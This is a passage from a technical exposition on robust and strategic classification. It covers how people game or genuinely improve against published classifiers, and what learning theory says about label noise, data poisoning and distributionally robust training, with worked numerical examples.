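| Remedy | Suitable when | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate radius for each input | The safe distance varies and the developer can estimate it | Relabel images at the edge of their assigned radius |
| Labels that change with the image | A moderate budget includes both changed and unchanged labels | Compare the training targets with human labels |
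| Projected Displacement | Large harmless changes matter, and examples of other classes show where the danger lies | Search for low-threat changes that alter the label |
| Augmentation and mixed training | The developer knows harmless changes, or can pay for labels on harmful ones | Test on invariance-based images from a different source |
| Abstaining | A wrong answer costs far more than no answer, and a simple family of rules fits the task | Measure how often an attacker can force the model to abstain |

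Some of these corrections can be combined. Human labels can replace the network's own predictions as targets for oracle-sensitive images, and a smaller radius reduces the noise in the ordinary half of mixed training. If the application needs the original input's label even after the attack has changed what the input shows, as with the tampered cheque, the copied label is the right target and these corrections should not replace it.

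## When people change their own features

Classifiers help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, and people who know how such a classifier works can change their own features before they apply. They want a favourable decision, whether or not it is correct, whereas the attackers in earlier sections want the classifier to err. The true label may also change, depending on what they do. A borrower who takes a money-management course may become more likely to repay, but one who spreads the same spending over different credit cards may get a better score without becoming a safer borrower.

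### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, and "Contestant" then changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the cost of the change. Jury wants its decisions to match the true labels of people's original features.

In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to decide admissions. Parents respond by filling the attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, even though it breaks no rule. The feature changes but the child's true label does not, so label invariance holds by definition.

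With real improvement, the label can change too. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives a loss for each case. Let 1 be the label people want, and let R(x) be the set of points where a person who starts at x may end up. A person stays at x if f already accepts them or if they can't reach any accepted point. Otherwise, they move to some accepted point within reach.

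The loss for gaming is the stability loss, which uses the original label, and the loss for improvement is the true-label loss, which uses the label of the changed features x′. In both, R(x) replaces the perturbation set S(x), so the possible changes depend on the classifier.

A person's label may depend on how they acquired their features, whereas a photograph's label depends only on its pixels. A home with 500 unread books has the same x′ as a home with 500 well-read ones, so nobody can determine the right label from x′ alone.

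### The same applicants under both assumptions

Suppose applicants' scores are uniformly distributed on [0, 1], those with scores of at least 0.60 are truly qualified, and each applicant can raise their score by up to 0.10. The table shows the results for four cut-offs.

| Accept from | Error if the rise is gaming | Error if the rise is improvement | Applicants who become qualified by improving |
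|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.62 | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.72 | 2% | 2% | 0% |

If the rise is gaming, a cutoff of 0.70 sorts applicants perfectly, because exactly those who started at 0.60 or above can reach it. However, qualified applicants who started below 0.70 must raise their scores too. The incentive-aware loss keeps their scores fixed, so it would count the 10% between 0.60 and 0.70 as wrongly rejected. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it is unfair for plainly qualified people to have to make an extra effort only because others might game.

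The 0.70 cut-off also makes no errors if the rise is improvement, but it leads no additional applicants to become qualified. Accepting from 0.60 would lead another 10% of applicants to become qualified.

Now suppose the learner knows only that the true threshold lies between 0.58 and 0.62. If the rise is improvement, accepting from 0.62 gives no error, because everyone who reaches 0.62 is qualified wherever the threshold lies in that range, and every qualified applicant below 0.62 can reach it. Under gaming, no single cut-off avoids errors for every threshold in the range. To avoid accepting anyone unqualified, the learner has to choose 0.72, which wrongly rejects the 2% of applicants between 0.60 and 0.62 if the true threshold is 0.60.

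When people can improve, it is safer to set the cut-off too high than too low. If the true threshold is 0.62 and the learner accepts from 0.60, the 2% of applicants between those scores are accepted but unqualified. The 10% below them may also raise their scores just far enough to be accepted, and they too will be unqualified. Setting the cut-off 0.02 too low can therefore produce an error rate of 12%. Setting it 0.02 too high produces no errors, because the qualified applicants who fall short can raise their scores to meet it.

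### Why telling them apart is a causal question

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, this is improvement. But perhaps skill leads people to contribute, and contributing teaches them nothing. Either explanation fits records showing that skilled engineers contribute more.

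The distinction depends on a counterfactual: what would this person's label be if they had changed their features, given the features they started with? Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f causes as

I(f) = (average label after people respond to f) − (average label before).

They say that a classifier f incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. I(f) is an average, so some people may still game a classifier that incentivises improvement.

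They then prove that designing such incentives requires causal knowledge. The proof supposes a procedure that always finds a classifier with positive I(f) or reports that none exists. To learn whether contributions cause skill, one could run the procedure with skill as the label and contributions as the only feature people can change. If it finds a classifier, contributions cause skill; otherwise, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every pair of linked variables would reveal the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram, which observational data generally can't do. The proof also assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average.

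Removing every feature that doesn't cause the label is not a reliable remedy. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark, rewarding the mark will increase knowledge. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the classifier uses only an effect of the label and people still improve, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. Choosing features therefore requires knowing which changes people find easy as well as what causes what.

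Intuition is a poor guide to either. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would.

### Learning when people game

Theorists study these problems with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a classifier whose error is within a chosen ε of the best in a given family. For ordinary classification, this is possible exactly when the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination.

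Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, show how ordinary training fails when people game the classifier. In their example, half the people are at x₁ and unqualified, and half are at x₂ and qualified. People at x₁ can pretend to be at x₂, and people at x₂ can pretend to be at x₃, where nobody starts. A classifier that fits the data accepts x₂ and rejects x₁. Everyone at x₁ then pretends to be at x₂, and the error is 50%. Accepting only x₃ gives no error, but nothing in the data leads ordinary training to choose it, since x₃ never appears there.

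Their remedy is to score each candidate classifier on the best decision each person in the training data could obtain from it. The number of examples this requires depends on the VC dimension of the "effective" classifiers, the rules describing who ends up accepted. Gaming can make this dimension smaller. Suppose a bank can choose any set of balances to accept, and customers can hide savings but not invent them. Everyone with at least the lowest accepted balance can then get in, so every rule is effectively a single threshold and the dimension falls from infinity to 1.

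The effective dimension can also be much larger than the original dimension. Zhang and Conitzer construct a family with dimension 1 whose effective dimension is arbitrarily large. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that if each person can imitate at most k others, the number of examples needed grows roughly with d log k, where d is the original dimension. Gaming therefore can't make a learnable family unlearnable while k is finite.

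A learner can also use only a classifier that nobody can benefit from gaming. This doesn't reduce accuracy if pretending is transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Pretending isn't transitive for the applicants in the example, because an applicant at 0.55 can reach 0.65 and one at 0.65 can reach 0.75, but one at 0.55 can't reach 0.75. If a rule that nobody can game accepts one score, it must also accept every lower score. The best such rule rejects all applicants and is wrong about 40% of them, whereas the 0.70 cut-off allows gaming and makes no errors.

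Computing a good classifier can be harder than finding enough data. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of changing features depends on a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, like the price of the extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

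### Learning when people improve

Attias and colleagues find that improvement can make perfect accuracy possible. For a threshold on a line, their learner accepts anyone who scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring qualified person in the training data. With the applicants above, this rule makes no errors if at least one training example falls between 0.60 and 0.70. The chance that 44 random examples all miss that range is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. Without improvement, no finite number of examples would locate the threshold exactly, so some error would remain.

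But improvement can make an easy problem impossible to learn. In one of their examples, scores are again uniform on [0, 1], and people are qualified if they score between ¼ and ¾, except at a single unknown score b. People in that middle range can't move, while everyone outside it can move anywhere. The learner will almost certainly never see b, and a mistake there would not matter if nobody could move. But if the learner accepts most of the middle range, it probably accepts b too, and the unqualified half of the population may all move to b and remain unqualified. If it rejects most of the middle range, it rejects many qualified people. The expected error is at least 25% however much data the learner has.

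This result assumes, pessimistically, that people who can reach several accepted points choose one where they are unqualified. Attias and colleagues defend the assumption as protection against unknown behaviour, and note that such points may take the least effort to reach. Still, half a population seems unlikely to converge on one exact score by accident.

Learning can even be harder under improvement than under gaming, because a qualified person may lose their qualification by changing. Attias and colleagues describe an athlete with good endurance who is judged on strength and so trains for strength at the expense of endurance. Under gaming, this athlete's label would stay the same. But if every available move leads to a qualified point, the error under improvement is never higher than under gaming.

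Sharma and Sun (2025) show in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* that a learner that must choose its classifier from a given family can succeed, whatever the data and the possible moves, exactly when the family meets two conditions. Its VC dimension must be finite, and for any training data with at least one unqualified person, it must contain a most cautious rule, which accepts only people whom every other rule consistent with the data also accepts.

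Thresholds pass this test, but rules that accept two separate intervals do not. Suppose the qualified examples are at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and an unqualified one is at 0.1. One consistent rule can reject 0.4 and another can reject 0.6, but a rule that rejects both and still accepts all the qualified examples would need three intervals. Sharma and Sun also extend the theory to mislabelled training data. For linear rules on certain bell-shaped distributions, their learner achieves exactly the lowest possible error, while an ordinary learner can only approach it.

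Attias and colleagues tested cautious classifiers on three real datasets, including census and law school records, and one synthetic dataset. Networks trained with a heavier penalty for wrong acceptances often started with more errors, but their error fell quickly as people were allowed to improve further, and it reached zero on the synthetic data. The true labels came from a decision tree fitted to the data, and the same tree relabeled people after they changed their features. The experiments therefore assume that every change has its full effect on the label, and can't show whether real people would improve in this way.

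### When a change is only partly real

Most real responses probably combine real improvement with changes that only raise the score. Suppose half of any rise in an applicant's score is real, so that someone who goes from 0.55 to 0.65 has a true level of 0.60. With a cutoff of 0.60, 10% of all applicants are now accepted while still unqualified. With a cutoff of 0.65, there are no errors, and 5% of all applicants become qualified.

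*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) treats changes to some features as real improvement and changes to others as gaming. People make whichever change raises their score most easily. If that change is a real improvement, the bank can use the true rule. If it is gaming, raising the cut-off keeps decisions accurate but gives up the chance to make people improve. Finding the rule that accepts the most qualified people and no unqualified ones is NP-hard in general, but it becomes easy if the bank chooses from a short list of possible criteria.

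A higher cut-off doesn't always discourage improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants choose between manipulating and improving. In one case, a firm that ignores this choice sets a lower cut-off than one that anticipates it, and many unqualified applicants manipulate while only some improve.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, do not sort features in advance. They assume that a person who moves to x′ becomes as likely to be qualified as the people who were already there. If 40% of borrowers with one score repay and 50% of those with a higher score do, a borrower who moves up to the higher score now repays with probability 50%. With a single feature, the best cut-off lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming, in the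 same order as 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 above. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

The central assumption is that people who change a feature will have the same outcomes as people who already had it. In the school admissions example, this implies that a child whose parents buy 500 unread books will do as well as other children with 500 books. The model therefore suits features that help cause success, such as completed training, better than features that merely accompany it.

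### Evidence that can settle the question

A bank can start by comparing borrowers who recently moved from a score of 0.55 to 0.65 with those who were at 0.65 all along. If both groups repay equally often, that suggests the first group improved, whereas repaying only as often as people who stayed at 0.55 suggests gaming. This comparison requires earlier scores, which a dataset with one entry per person does not contain.

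The comparison can still mislead, because people who make the effort to raise their scores may be more diligent to begin with. The bank could avoid this problem by inviting a random half of applicants to take a money-management course, then comparing the repayment rate of everyone invited, including those who declined, with that of everyone not invited. If the invited group's scores rise but its repayment rate does not, the rise is gaming. Because the bank sees repayment only from people who receive loans, it must lend to both groups by the same rule, and that rule can't depend on the new scores.

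Changes to the classifier can also serve as experiments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses people's responses to such changes to find out which features affect the label. If a lender starts to reward a feature and people change it, the lender can check whether outcomes change too. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier work that used published classifiers in a similar way, but only to predict numerical scores. It stresses that every such method needs some causal assumptions. For example, a recession that coincides with the new rule could hide a real improvement.

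Testers should study the action people take as well as the feature it changes. A course in mathematics and a course in exam technique can both raise a student's mathematics mark, but they affect the student's knowledge differently. Testers can learn little about one course from an experiment with the other, and people may switch to the easier course once the mark matters.

If such evidence isn't available, treating the change as gaming is usually the safer mistake. When the true threshold lies between 0.58 and 0.62, accepting from 0.70 gives an error of at most 2%, whether the rise is improvement or gaming. Accepting from 0.62 gives no error if the rise is improvement, but between 6% and 10% if it is gaming. Shrivastava and colleagues find that the best classifier for gaming is a better substitute for the classifier they want than one that ignores people's responses. But treating the change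 as gaming gives applicants who could have become qualified no reason to try.

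## How learning frameworks treat attacks on training labels

An attacker who poisons the training data leaves alone the inputs that the trained model later receives. Suppose a spammer slips wrongly labelled emails into the data from which a filter learns. When an ordinary spam email arrives later, its correct label is still "spam", and a filter that answers "not spam" is wrong. Let f(x; S) be the answer on input x of a classifier trained on data S, and let S′ be the data after the attack. The error is the probability that

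f(x; S′) ≠ O(x).

The attacker cannot move x, so the perturbation set contains only x, and the stability, true-label and constrained-adversary losses are equal. Nobody has to assume label invariance to define the error. But S contains labels as well as inputs, so a framework for poisoning must state whether the attacker may change them. (A backdoor attack plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to a test input, so anyone who studies one has to settle both questions.)

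### What the attacker touches

| What changes | Are the training labels still correct? | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Not where a label flips | Random classification noise, Massart noise, label flipping |
| Inputs, with correct labels | Yes | Clean-label poisoning |
| Inputs and labels | Not necessarily | Malicious noise, nasty noise |

The question of label invariance also arises when an attacker alters training inputs. Under the classification in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a clean label must be correct for the altered input, so the label has to change if the alteration moves the input into another class. An attacker who turns a training photograph of a frog into one of a deer and keeps the label "frog" has therefore made the label wrong without editing it. A developer who only checks whether the labels were edited would miss this.

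Who picks the examples also matters. Diochnos uses "noise" only for models in which chance decides, as the data are generated, which examples an attacker may corrupt. In poisoning, the attacker picks which examples to corrupt, within a fixed budget. Older papers don't follow this convention; what they call nasty noise counts as poisoning under it.

Label noise is also classified by what a flip depends on. Labels are noisy "completely at random" if the chance of a flip depends on neither the input nor its class, "at random" if it depends on either, and "not at random" if an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Some applied papers use "not at random" for noise that depends on the input, such as labeling errors caused by blurry photographs, so the term doesn't always imply an attacker.

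### Labels that chance corrupts

In random classification noise, the weakest model, every label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half. Angluin and Laird, who proposed the model in 1988, showed that a learner can still get as close to a perfect classifier as it likes, given enough data and a family of rules that contains the correct one. A rule with true error R disagrees with a recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

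(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

At η = 10%, the perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 14%. The noise narrows the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 4 but can't reverse their order. On a large enough sample, the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore close to the best one.

A narrower gap takes more data to detect. For a family of N rules, the number of examples that guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ is at most

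2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

With 1,000 rules, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 examples without noise, 13,200 at 10% noise and 212,000 at 40%. To use the formula, the learner needs an upper bound on η. It can estimate one from the data, because the best rule's rate of disagreement with the observed labels approaches η as the number of examples grows.

Having enough data doesn't make the computation easy. FIND-S, the algorithm for conjunctions mentioned earlier, drops a bit from its list as soon as one example with label 1 has a 0 in that position, so a single wrong label can make it drop a bit that belongs there. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the monotone conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard. A learner can avoid solving that problem by using many examples together to decide whether to drop each bit. No similar method is known for parities, and several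 cryptographic systems rely on the belief that learning parities from noisy labels is hard.

Massart noise lets the flip rate η(x) vary between inputs, up to a limit below one half. This is more realistic, since annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous inputs. The correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, because wherever another rule is wrong, its probability of disagreeing is higher by 1 − 2η(x). But the noise can change how the other rules rank. Suppose one rule is wrong on 5% of inputs, where labels never flip, and another is wrong on 6%, where labels flip 10% of the time. The first disagrees with the labels 5 percentage points more often than the correct rule does, and the second only 4.8, so the worse rule looks better. If the family doesn't contain the correct rule, a learner may therefore pick the worse of the two however much data it has.

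Results for Massart noise also differ in which labels they use to measure error. Diochnos describes an efficient algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues for learning linear classifiers. The classifier it produces has an error, measured against the noisy labels, that exceeds the highest flip rate by at most a small ε. If the highest flip rate is 10% but labels flip only 2% of the time on average, a classifier that disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels disagrees with between 8% and 10% of the true labels.

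Under malicious classification noise, each label is still selected at random with probability η, but an attacker decides whether to flip it and may base the decision on everything generated so far. Sloan showed that the learner needs no more data than under random noise. To see why, suppose every selected label is flipped, and then the attacker restores some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from any other rule, so the correct rule's lead can't shrink. The attacker's best plan against a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore to flip every selected label, which is the same as random noise.

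### Attackers who replace whole examples

In malicious noise, which Valiant introduced, chance offers the attacker each example with probability η, and the attacker may replace both its input and its label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% at a rate of 10%. Diochnos gives a proof with just two inputs, u and v, and two candidate rules that agree on u and disagree on v. Let v make up one ninth of all inputs. Whenever the attacker gets an opportunity, they submit v with the wrong label. The training data then consist of:

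- u with its correct label, 0.9 × 8/9 = 80%;
- v with its correct label, 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%;
- v with the wrong label, 10%.

The mixture is the same whichever rule is correct, so more data can't help. Any answer on v is wrong under one of the two rules, and the error is then one ninth. (A classifier that tossed a coin each time it saw v would average half that error under both rules. The theorem covers only classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input.)

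A learner can also get this close. The correct rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, so the rule with the fewest disagreements disagrees with at most about 10% of the sample. Even if all of those disagreements are with the honest 90%, the rule's error on the honest examples is at most one ninth. The honest examples were selected at random, so they are a fair sample, and with enough data the rule's true error is at most slightly above one ninth.

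In the nasty noise model of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, the attacker sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to replace. At 10% corruption, the lowest error a learner can guarantee rises to 20%. Suppose input v from the same two-input example makes up just under 20% of the data, and the attacker flips half of its labels, which corrupts just under 10% of the sample. Then v appears equally often with each label whichever rule is correct, so the learner cannot tell which label is right. A learner can achieve 20% by choosing the rule that disagrees least with the corrupted data. That rule differs from the corrupted data on at most 10% of examples, and the corrupted data differ from the original data on at most another 10%, so the rule errs on at most 20% of the original, fairly drawn sample.

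The limit nearly doubles because each flip removes a correct example of v and adds a wrong one. Under malicious noise, the attacker can add wrong examples of v, but they replace honest examples chosen at random from the whole sample.

This nasty attack changes only labels, so an attacker limited to label flipping can do equally well. Diochnos gives another example, using strings of bits whose label depends only on how many 1s they contain. A learner that minimises disagreements predicts the most common label for each count. The attacker selects counts that together cover just under 20% of strings and flips slightly more than half of the labels at each count. By flipping about 10% of the labels in the sample, the attacker makes the learner wrong on almost 20% of inputs.

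### Harm from correct examples

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, study an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples to the training set but can't alter or remove the existing ones. The attacker knows the original training set, the correct rule and one particular test input. If the family of rules contains the correct one, a learner that fits all its data keeps a low overall error, because the original examples remain and the added ones are consistent with the correct rule. But the attacker can still control which inputs the remaining errors fall on.

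Suppose a learner picks an interval within [0, 1] and labels inputs inside it 1 and all others 0, while the correct label is 0 everywhere. It picks the longest interval that contains no training example labeled 0. With training examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all labeled 0, it gives label 1 to everything between 0.5 and 0.9 and correctly labels a test input at 0.3. An attacker can cause a mistake at 0.3 by adding an example at 0.7 with its correct label of 0. The longest gap then runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so the learner gives 0.3 the label 1. If inputs are uniformly distributed, this addition lowers the overall error from 40% to 30%, so a developer who tracked accuracy would see an improvement.

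Blum and colleagues define the attackable rate as the share of test inputs for which adding some set of correctly labelled examples to the training data causes a mistake. For this learner it is 100%, however many training examples it starts with, provided that no single input has positive probability. Another learner returns the shortest interval containing all the examples with label 1, or no interval if there are none. Its attackable rate is no higher than its ordinary error, because correct additions can only extend its interval towards the true one. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, so training error does not distinguish them.

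The cautious learner extends to every family of rules in which the overlap of two rules also belongs to the family, such as boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The learner of Balcan and colleagues, which abstains where the rules that fit the data disagree, also works, because adding correctly labelled examples never rules out the correct rule.

Linear classifiers are harder to protect. In two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if the data come arbitrarily close to the boundary. A gap between the classes makes a guarantee possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A support vector machine, which picks the boundary furthest from both classes, can need exponentially many examples even if the gap is large and the attacker adds only one example.

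If the attacker can make at most t additions, every family with a finite VC dimension d is learnable. About dt/ε training examples are then enough for an attackable rate of ε, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and some families need that many. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, each further addition that the learner must withstand requires on the order of a thousand more training examples.

An attacker who may also replace training examples can do more damage with correct labels. Blum and colleagues cite results by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and others showing that if a learner already has some real chance of failing on a test input, the attacker can make failure almost certain by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones. For 10,000 examples, that is about 100, or 1% of the data.

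### Aiming at one test input

The most powerful attacker in this series sees the training set and the test input, and may then replace a share η of the training examples with anything. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define the error as the probability that some permitted attack makes the learner wrong on a random test input. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021 that this error can approach zero only if η does too, which happens when the number of examples the attacker may replace grows more slowly than the training set. For a constant η, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is again the VC dimension.

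The factor d arises because the attacker can see the test input before choosing which labels to corrupt. Suppose that ten inputs each have a probability of just under 2%, that their labels are unrelated, and that the attacker may corrupt 1% of the data. An attacker who doesn't know the test input can balance the labels of only one of the ten, which makes the correct label unclear for just under 2% of test inputs. If the attacker knows the test input, they can use the whole 1% on it. All ten inputs are then vulnerable, so a learner that takes the majority label for each can fail on nearly 20% of test inputs. Averaged over the possible labellings, no learner can have an error rate below half of that.

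Hanneke and colleagues separate this error into ordinary error and prediction stability, which requires that no permitted attack changes the learner's answer on x, whether or not that answer is correct. Prediction stability is the training-time counterpart of the prediction-change definition, and like that definition, it can be met by always giving the same answer.

### The limits at 10% corruption

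The table covers the case where data is plentiful, the correct rule belongs to a family with finite VC dimension d, and the input distribution is the most favorable one for the attacker. A lower error may be possible on a particular dataset.

| Model | Who picks the examples | What the attacker or chance changes | Lowest error a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Labels | Approaches 0% |
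| Massart noise, at most 10% at any input | Chance | Labels | Approaches 0% |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Labels, if the attacker wishes | Approaches 0% |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Inputs and labels | 11.1% |
| Label flipping with a budget | Attacker | Labels | 20% |
| Nasty noise | Attacker | Inputs and labels | 20% |
| Clean-label additions against one test input | Attacker, who knows the test input | Adds correct examples | Near 0% for some families, of order d × 10% for others |
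| Targeted replacement | Attacker, who knows the test input | Inputs and labels | Of order d × 10%, and at least 20% |

The proofs for the last two rows leave out constants, so they give no exact percentage. The clean-label figure comes from the formula dt/ε, with t set to a tenth of the number of training examples. When d is 10 or more, the theorems offer no useful protection at this rate.

Choosing which examples to corrupt helps an attacker more than rewriting the inputs does. When 10% of training examples are corrupted, an attacker who chooses the examples but only flips their labels can force an error of 20%, while one who rewrites whole examples at random positions can force 11.1%. A claim that a method tolerates "10% label noise" therefore means little unless we know whether the flipped labels are chosen at random or by an attacker. Tolerating random flips requires only enough data,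 but if an attacker chooses which labels to flip, no method can guarantee an error much below 20% on every task.

### When no classifier is perfect

Blum and colleagues restrict their theory to families that contain a perfect rule because, they write, it is otherwise unclear how best to define "clean-label". If no rule in the family is perfect, even adding correctly labeled training examples can raise the overall error. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the correct label is 1 between 0.5 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere, and every rule in the family switches once from 0 to 1. The best rule switches at 0.5 and errs on the 10% of inputs above 0.9. In a sample of 1,000 examples, it mislabels about 100, while a rule that always answers 0 mislabels about 400.

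An attacker then adds 350 examples at 0.95, all correctly labeled 0. The rule that switches at 0.5 now disagrees with 450 labels, while the constant rule still disagrees with 400, so the learner picks the constant rule and its true error rises to 40%. The attack works by changing how often each input appears in the training data, because a learner that has to make some errors will make them on inputs with few examples.

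Defining the correct label is a further difficulty when annotators disagree. Take an email that 70% of annotators call spam, and which appears 100 times in the training data with labels in that proportion. There are at least three candidates for a "clean" addition:

- Any label that a real annotator might give. The attacker can then add 50 copies with the label "not spam", and the majority changes from 70–30 for spam to 80–70 against it. This is close to label flipping.
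- Only the most probable label. The attacker can no longer do this, but 30 of the original 100 examples aren't clean either.
- The label that the best rule in the family gives. In the example with one switch, the best rule answers 1 at 0.95, so a "clean" example there would carry the wrong label.

A researcher could instead require that fresh annotators label whatever the attacker submits, assigning each label as often as they normally would for that input. The attacker then controls the inputs but not the labels, much like someone who posts pictures on the web for others to collect and label.

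Targeted attacks also do more damage here. Let OPT be the error of the best rule in the family without an attack. Hanneke and colleagues construct a learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of OPT, plus a term proportional to dη. They also prove that the multiple can't be 1 for deterministic learners, because an attacker can force any such learner to have an error of at least 2 × OPT on some task with only two candidate rules. For example, if the better rule errs on 5% of inputs, the attacker can make the learner err on at least 10%.

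### Putting a price on a label change

Noise models count corrupted examples. Distributionally robust optimisation instead gives the attacker one budget to spend on inputs and labels together. Let P be the distribution of the training data. The attacker may replace it with any distribution Q that is close enough, and the learner chooses weights w for the worst case:

min over w of [ max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of the average loss under Q ].

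W(P, Q) is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost at which one can turn P into Q by moving examples. Changing the example (x, y) into (x′, y′) costs

‖x − x′‖ + k · 1[y′ ≠ y],

so flipping a label costs as much as moving an input by a distance of k. With k = 0.5 and a budget of ρ = 0.05, the attacker can flip 10% of the labels, or move every input by 0.05, or flip 5% and move the inputs by 0.025 on average.

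If k is infinite, the attacker can change only inputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use an infinite k for supervised learning. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, do the same when they rewrite adversarial training as a problem of this kind. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, point out that the attacker then can't change how common each class is, so if 30% of the training emails are spam, 30% are still spam in every Q.

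Kim and Kwon obtain the familiar ball around each input as a special case, using the same zero-or-infinite cost function as in the overlap bounds for images. If the cost instead grows with distance, the budget limits only the average cost, so the attacker can leave 99% of the inputs unchanged and move the other 1% a hundred times as far.

Setting k to infinity keeps the recorded label fixed even if the input changes class, as adversarial training does. The cost function therefore assumes label invariance, although the oracle doesn't appear in it. A cost function for clean-label attackers would have to use the oracle. It would add no cost for a label change when y′ = O(x′) and assign infinite cost to any altered example whose label is wrong.

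### Deriving the loss when flips are possible

When k is finite, the worst case has a simple form for linear classifiers. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the margin of an example be m = y(w·x). The margin is positive if the classifier is right, and larger if it is more confident. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), written loss(m) below.

1. Sinha and colleagues restate a duality theorem by which the worst average loss equals the minimum, over L ≥ 0, of Lρ plus the average of a modified loss. The modified loss of an example is the highest value of loss(x′, y′) − L × cost that the attacker can reach from it. The multiplier L acts as a price per unit of cost.
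2. If the attacker keeps the label and moves the input by a distance r, the margin falls by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w if distances are ordinary straight-line ones. The logistic loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the attacker gains at most r‖w‖ and pays Lr. If L is at least ‖w‖, moving never pays.
3. If L is smaller than ‖w‖ and inputs can lie anywhere, the attacker profits without limit by moving further and further. The minimum therefore never uses such an L.
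4. If the attacker flips the label, the margin becomes −m and the price is Lk. Moving the input as well doesn't pay, for the same reason as before.

The modified loss of each example is therefore

max( loss(m), loss(−m) − Lk ).

At m = 2, the ordinary loss is 0.127 and the loss with a flipped label is 2.127. If Lk = 1.5, subtracting this penalty from the flipped-label loss gives a modified loss of 0.627. If Lk is 2 or more, the attacker gains nothing by flipping this example's label.

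The threshold depends on the margin. Since loss(−m) = loss(m) + m, the formula is the same as

loss(m) + max(0, m − Lk),

and a flip pays exactly when m exceeds Lk. For Lk = 1.5:

| Margin m | Ordinary loss | Flipped loss minus price | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | −0.526 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.187 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 3.507 | 3.507 |

The attacker flips the labels of the examples that the classifier gets right with the most confidence, because wrong labels do the most damage there. In ordinary training, raising an example's margin always lowers the loss. With a finite k, the modified loss is lowest at a margin of m = Lk and rises beyond it, which discourages higher confidence.

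The budget determines L. If flipping is the attacker's best use of the whole budget, the minimising L is the value at which a share ρ/k of the examples have margins above Lk. With ρ = 0.05 and k = 0.5, the attacker flips only the labels of the 10% of examples with the largest margins. If k is infinite, the second term disappears, L falls to ‖w‖, and the learner minimises the average logistic loss plus ρ‖w‖, which is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

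Neural networks have no such formula. Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty L and use gradient steps to search for the worst x′, which provably works if the loss is smooth and L is large enough. A finite k would add little difficulty, since a program could run the search once for each possible label and subtract Lk from the result when the label is wrong.

### What the price means for poisoned data

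If an attacker has flipped 10% of the training labels, the clean data lie within a distance of 0.1k of the training data, because each label flipped back adds k to the total and the distance is the average over all examples. If the budget ρ is at least 0.1k, the clean data are among the distributions over which the worst-case loss is taken, so that loss is an upper bound on the loss on clean data. If k is infinite, the guarantee covers only input changes, and the clean data are infinitely far away and fall outside it for any finite ρ.

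This limit can be loose because the method guards against the most harmful flips to another 10% of the labels, on top of the flips already in the data. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

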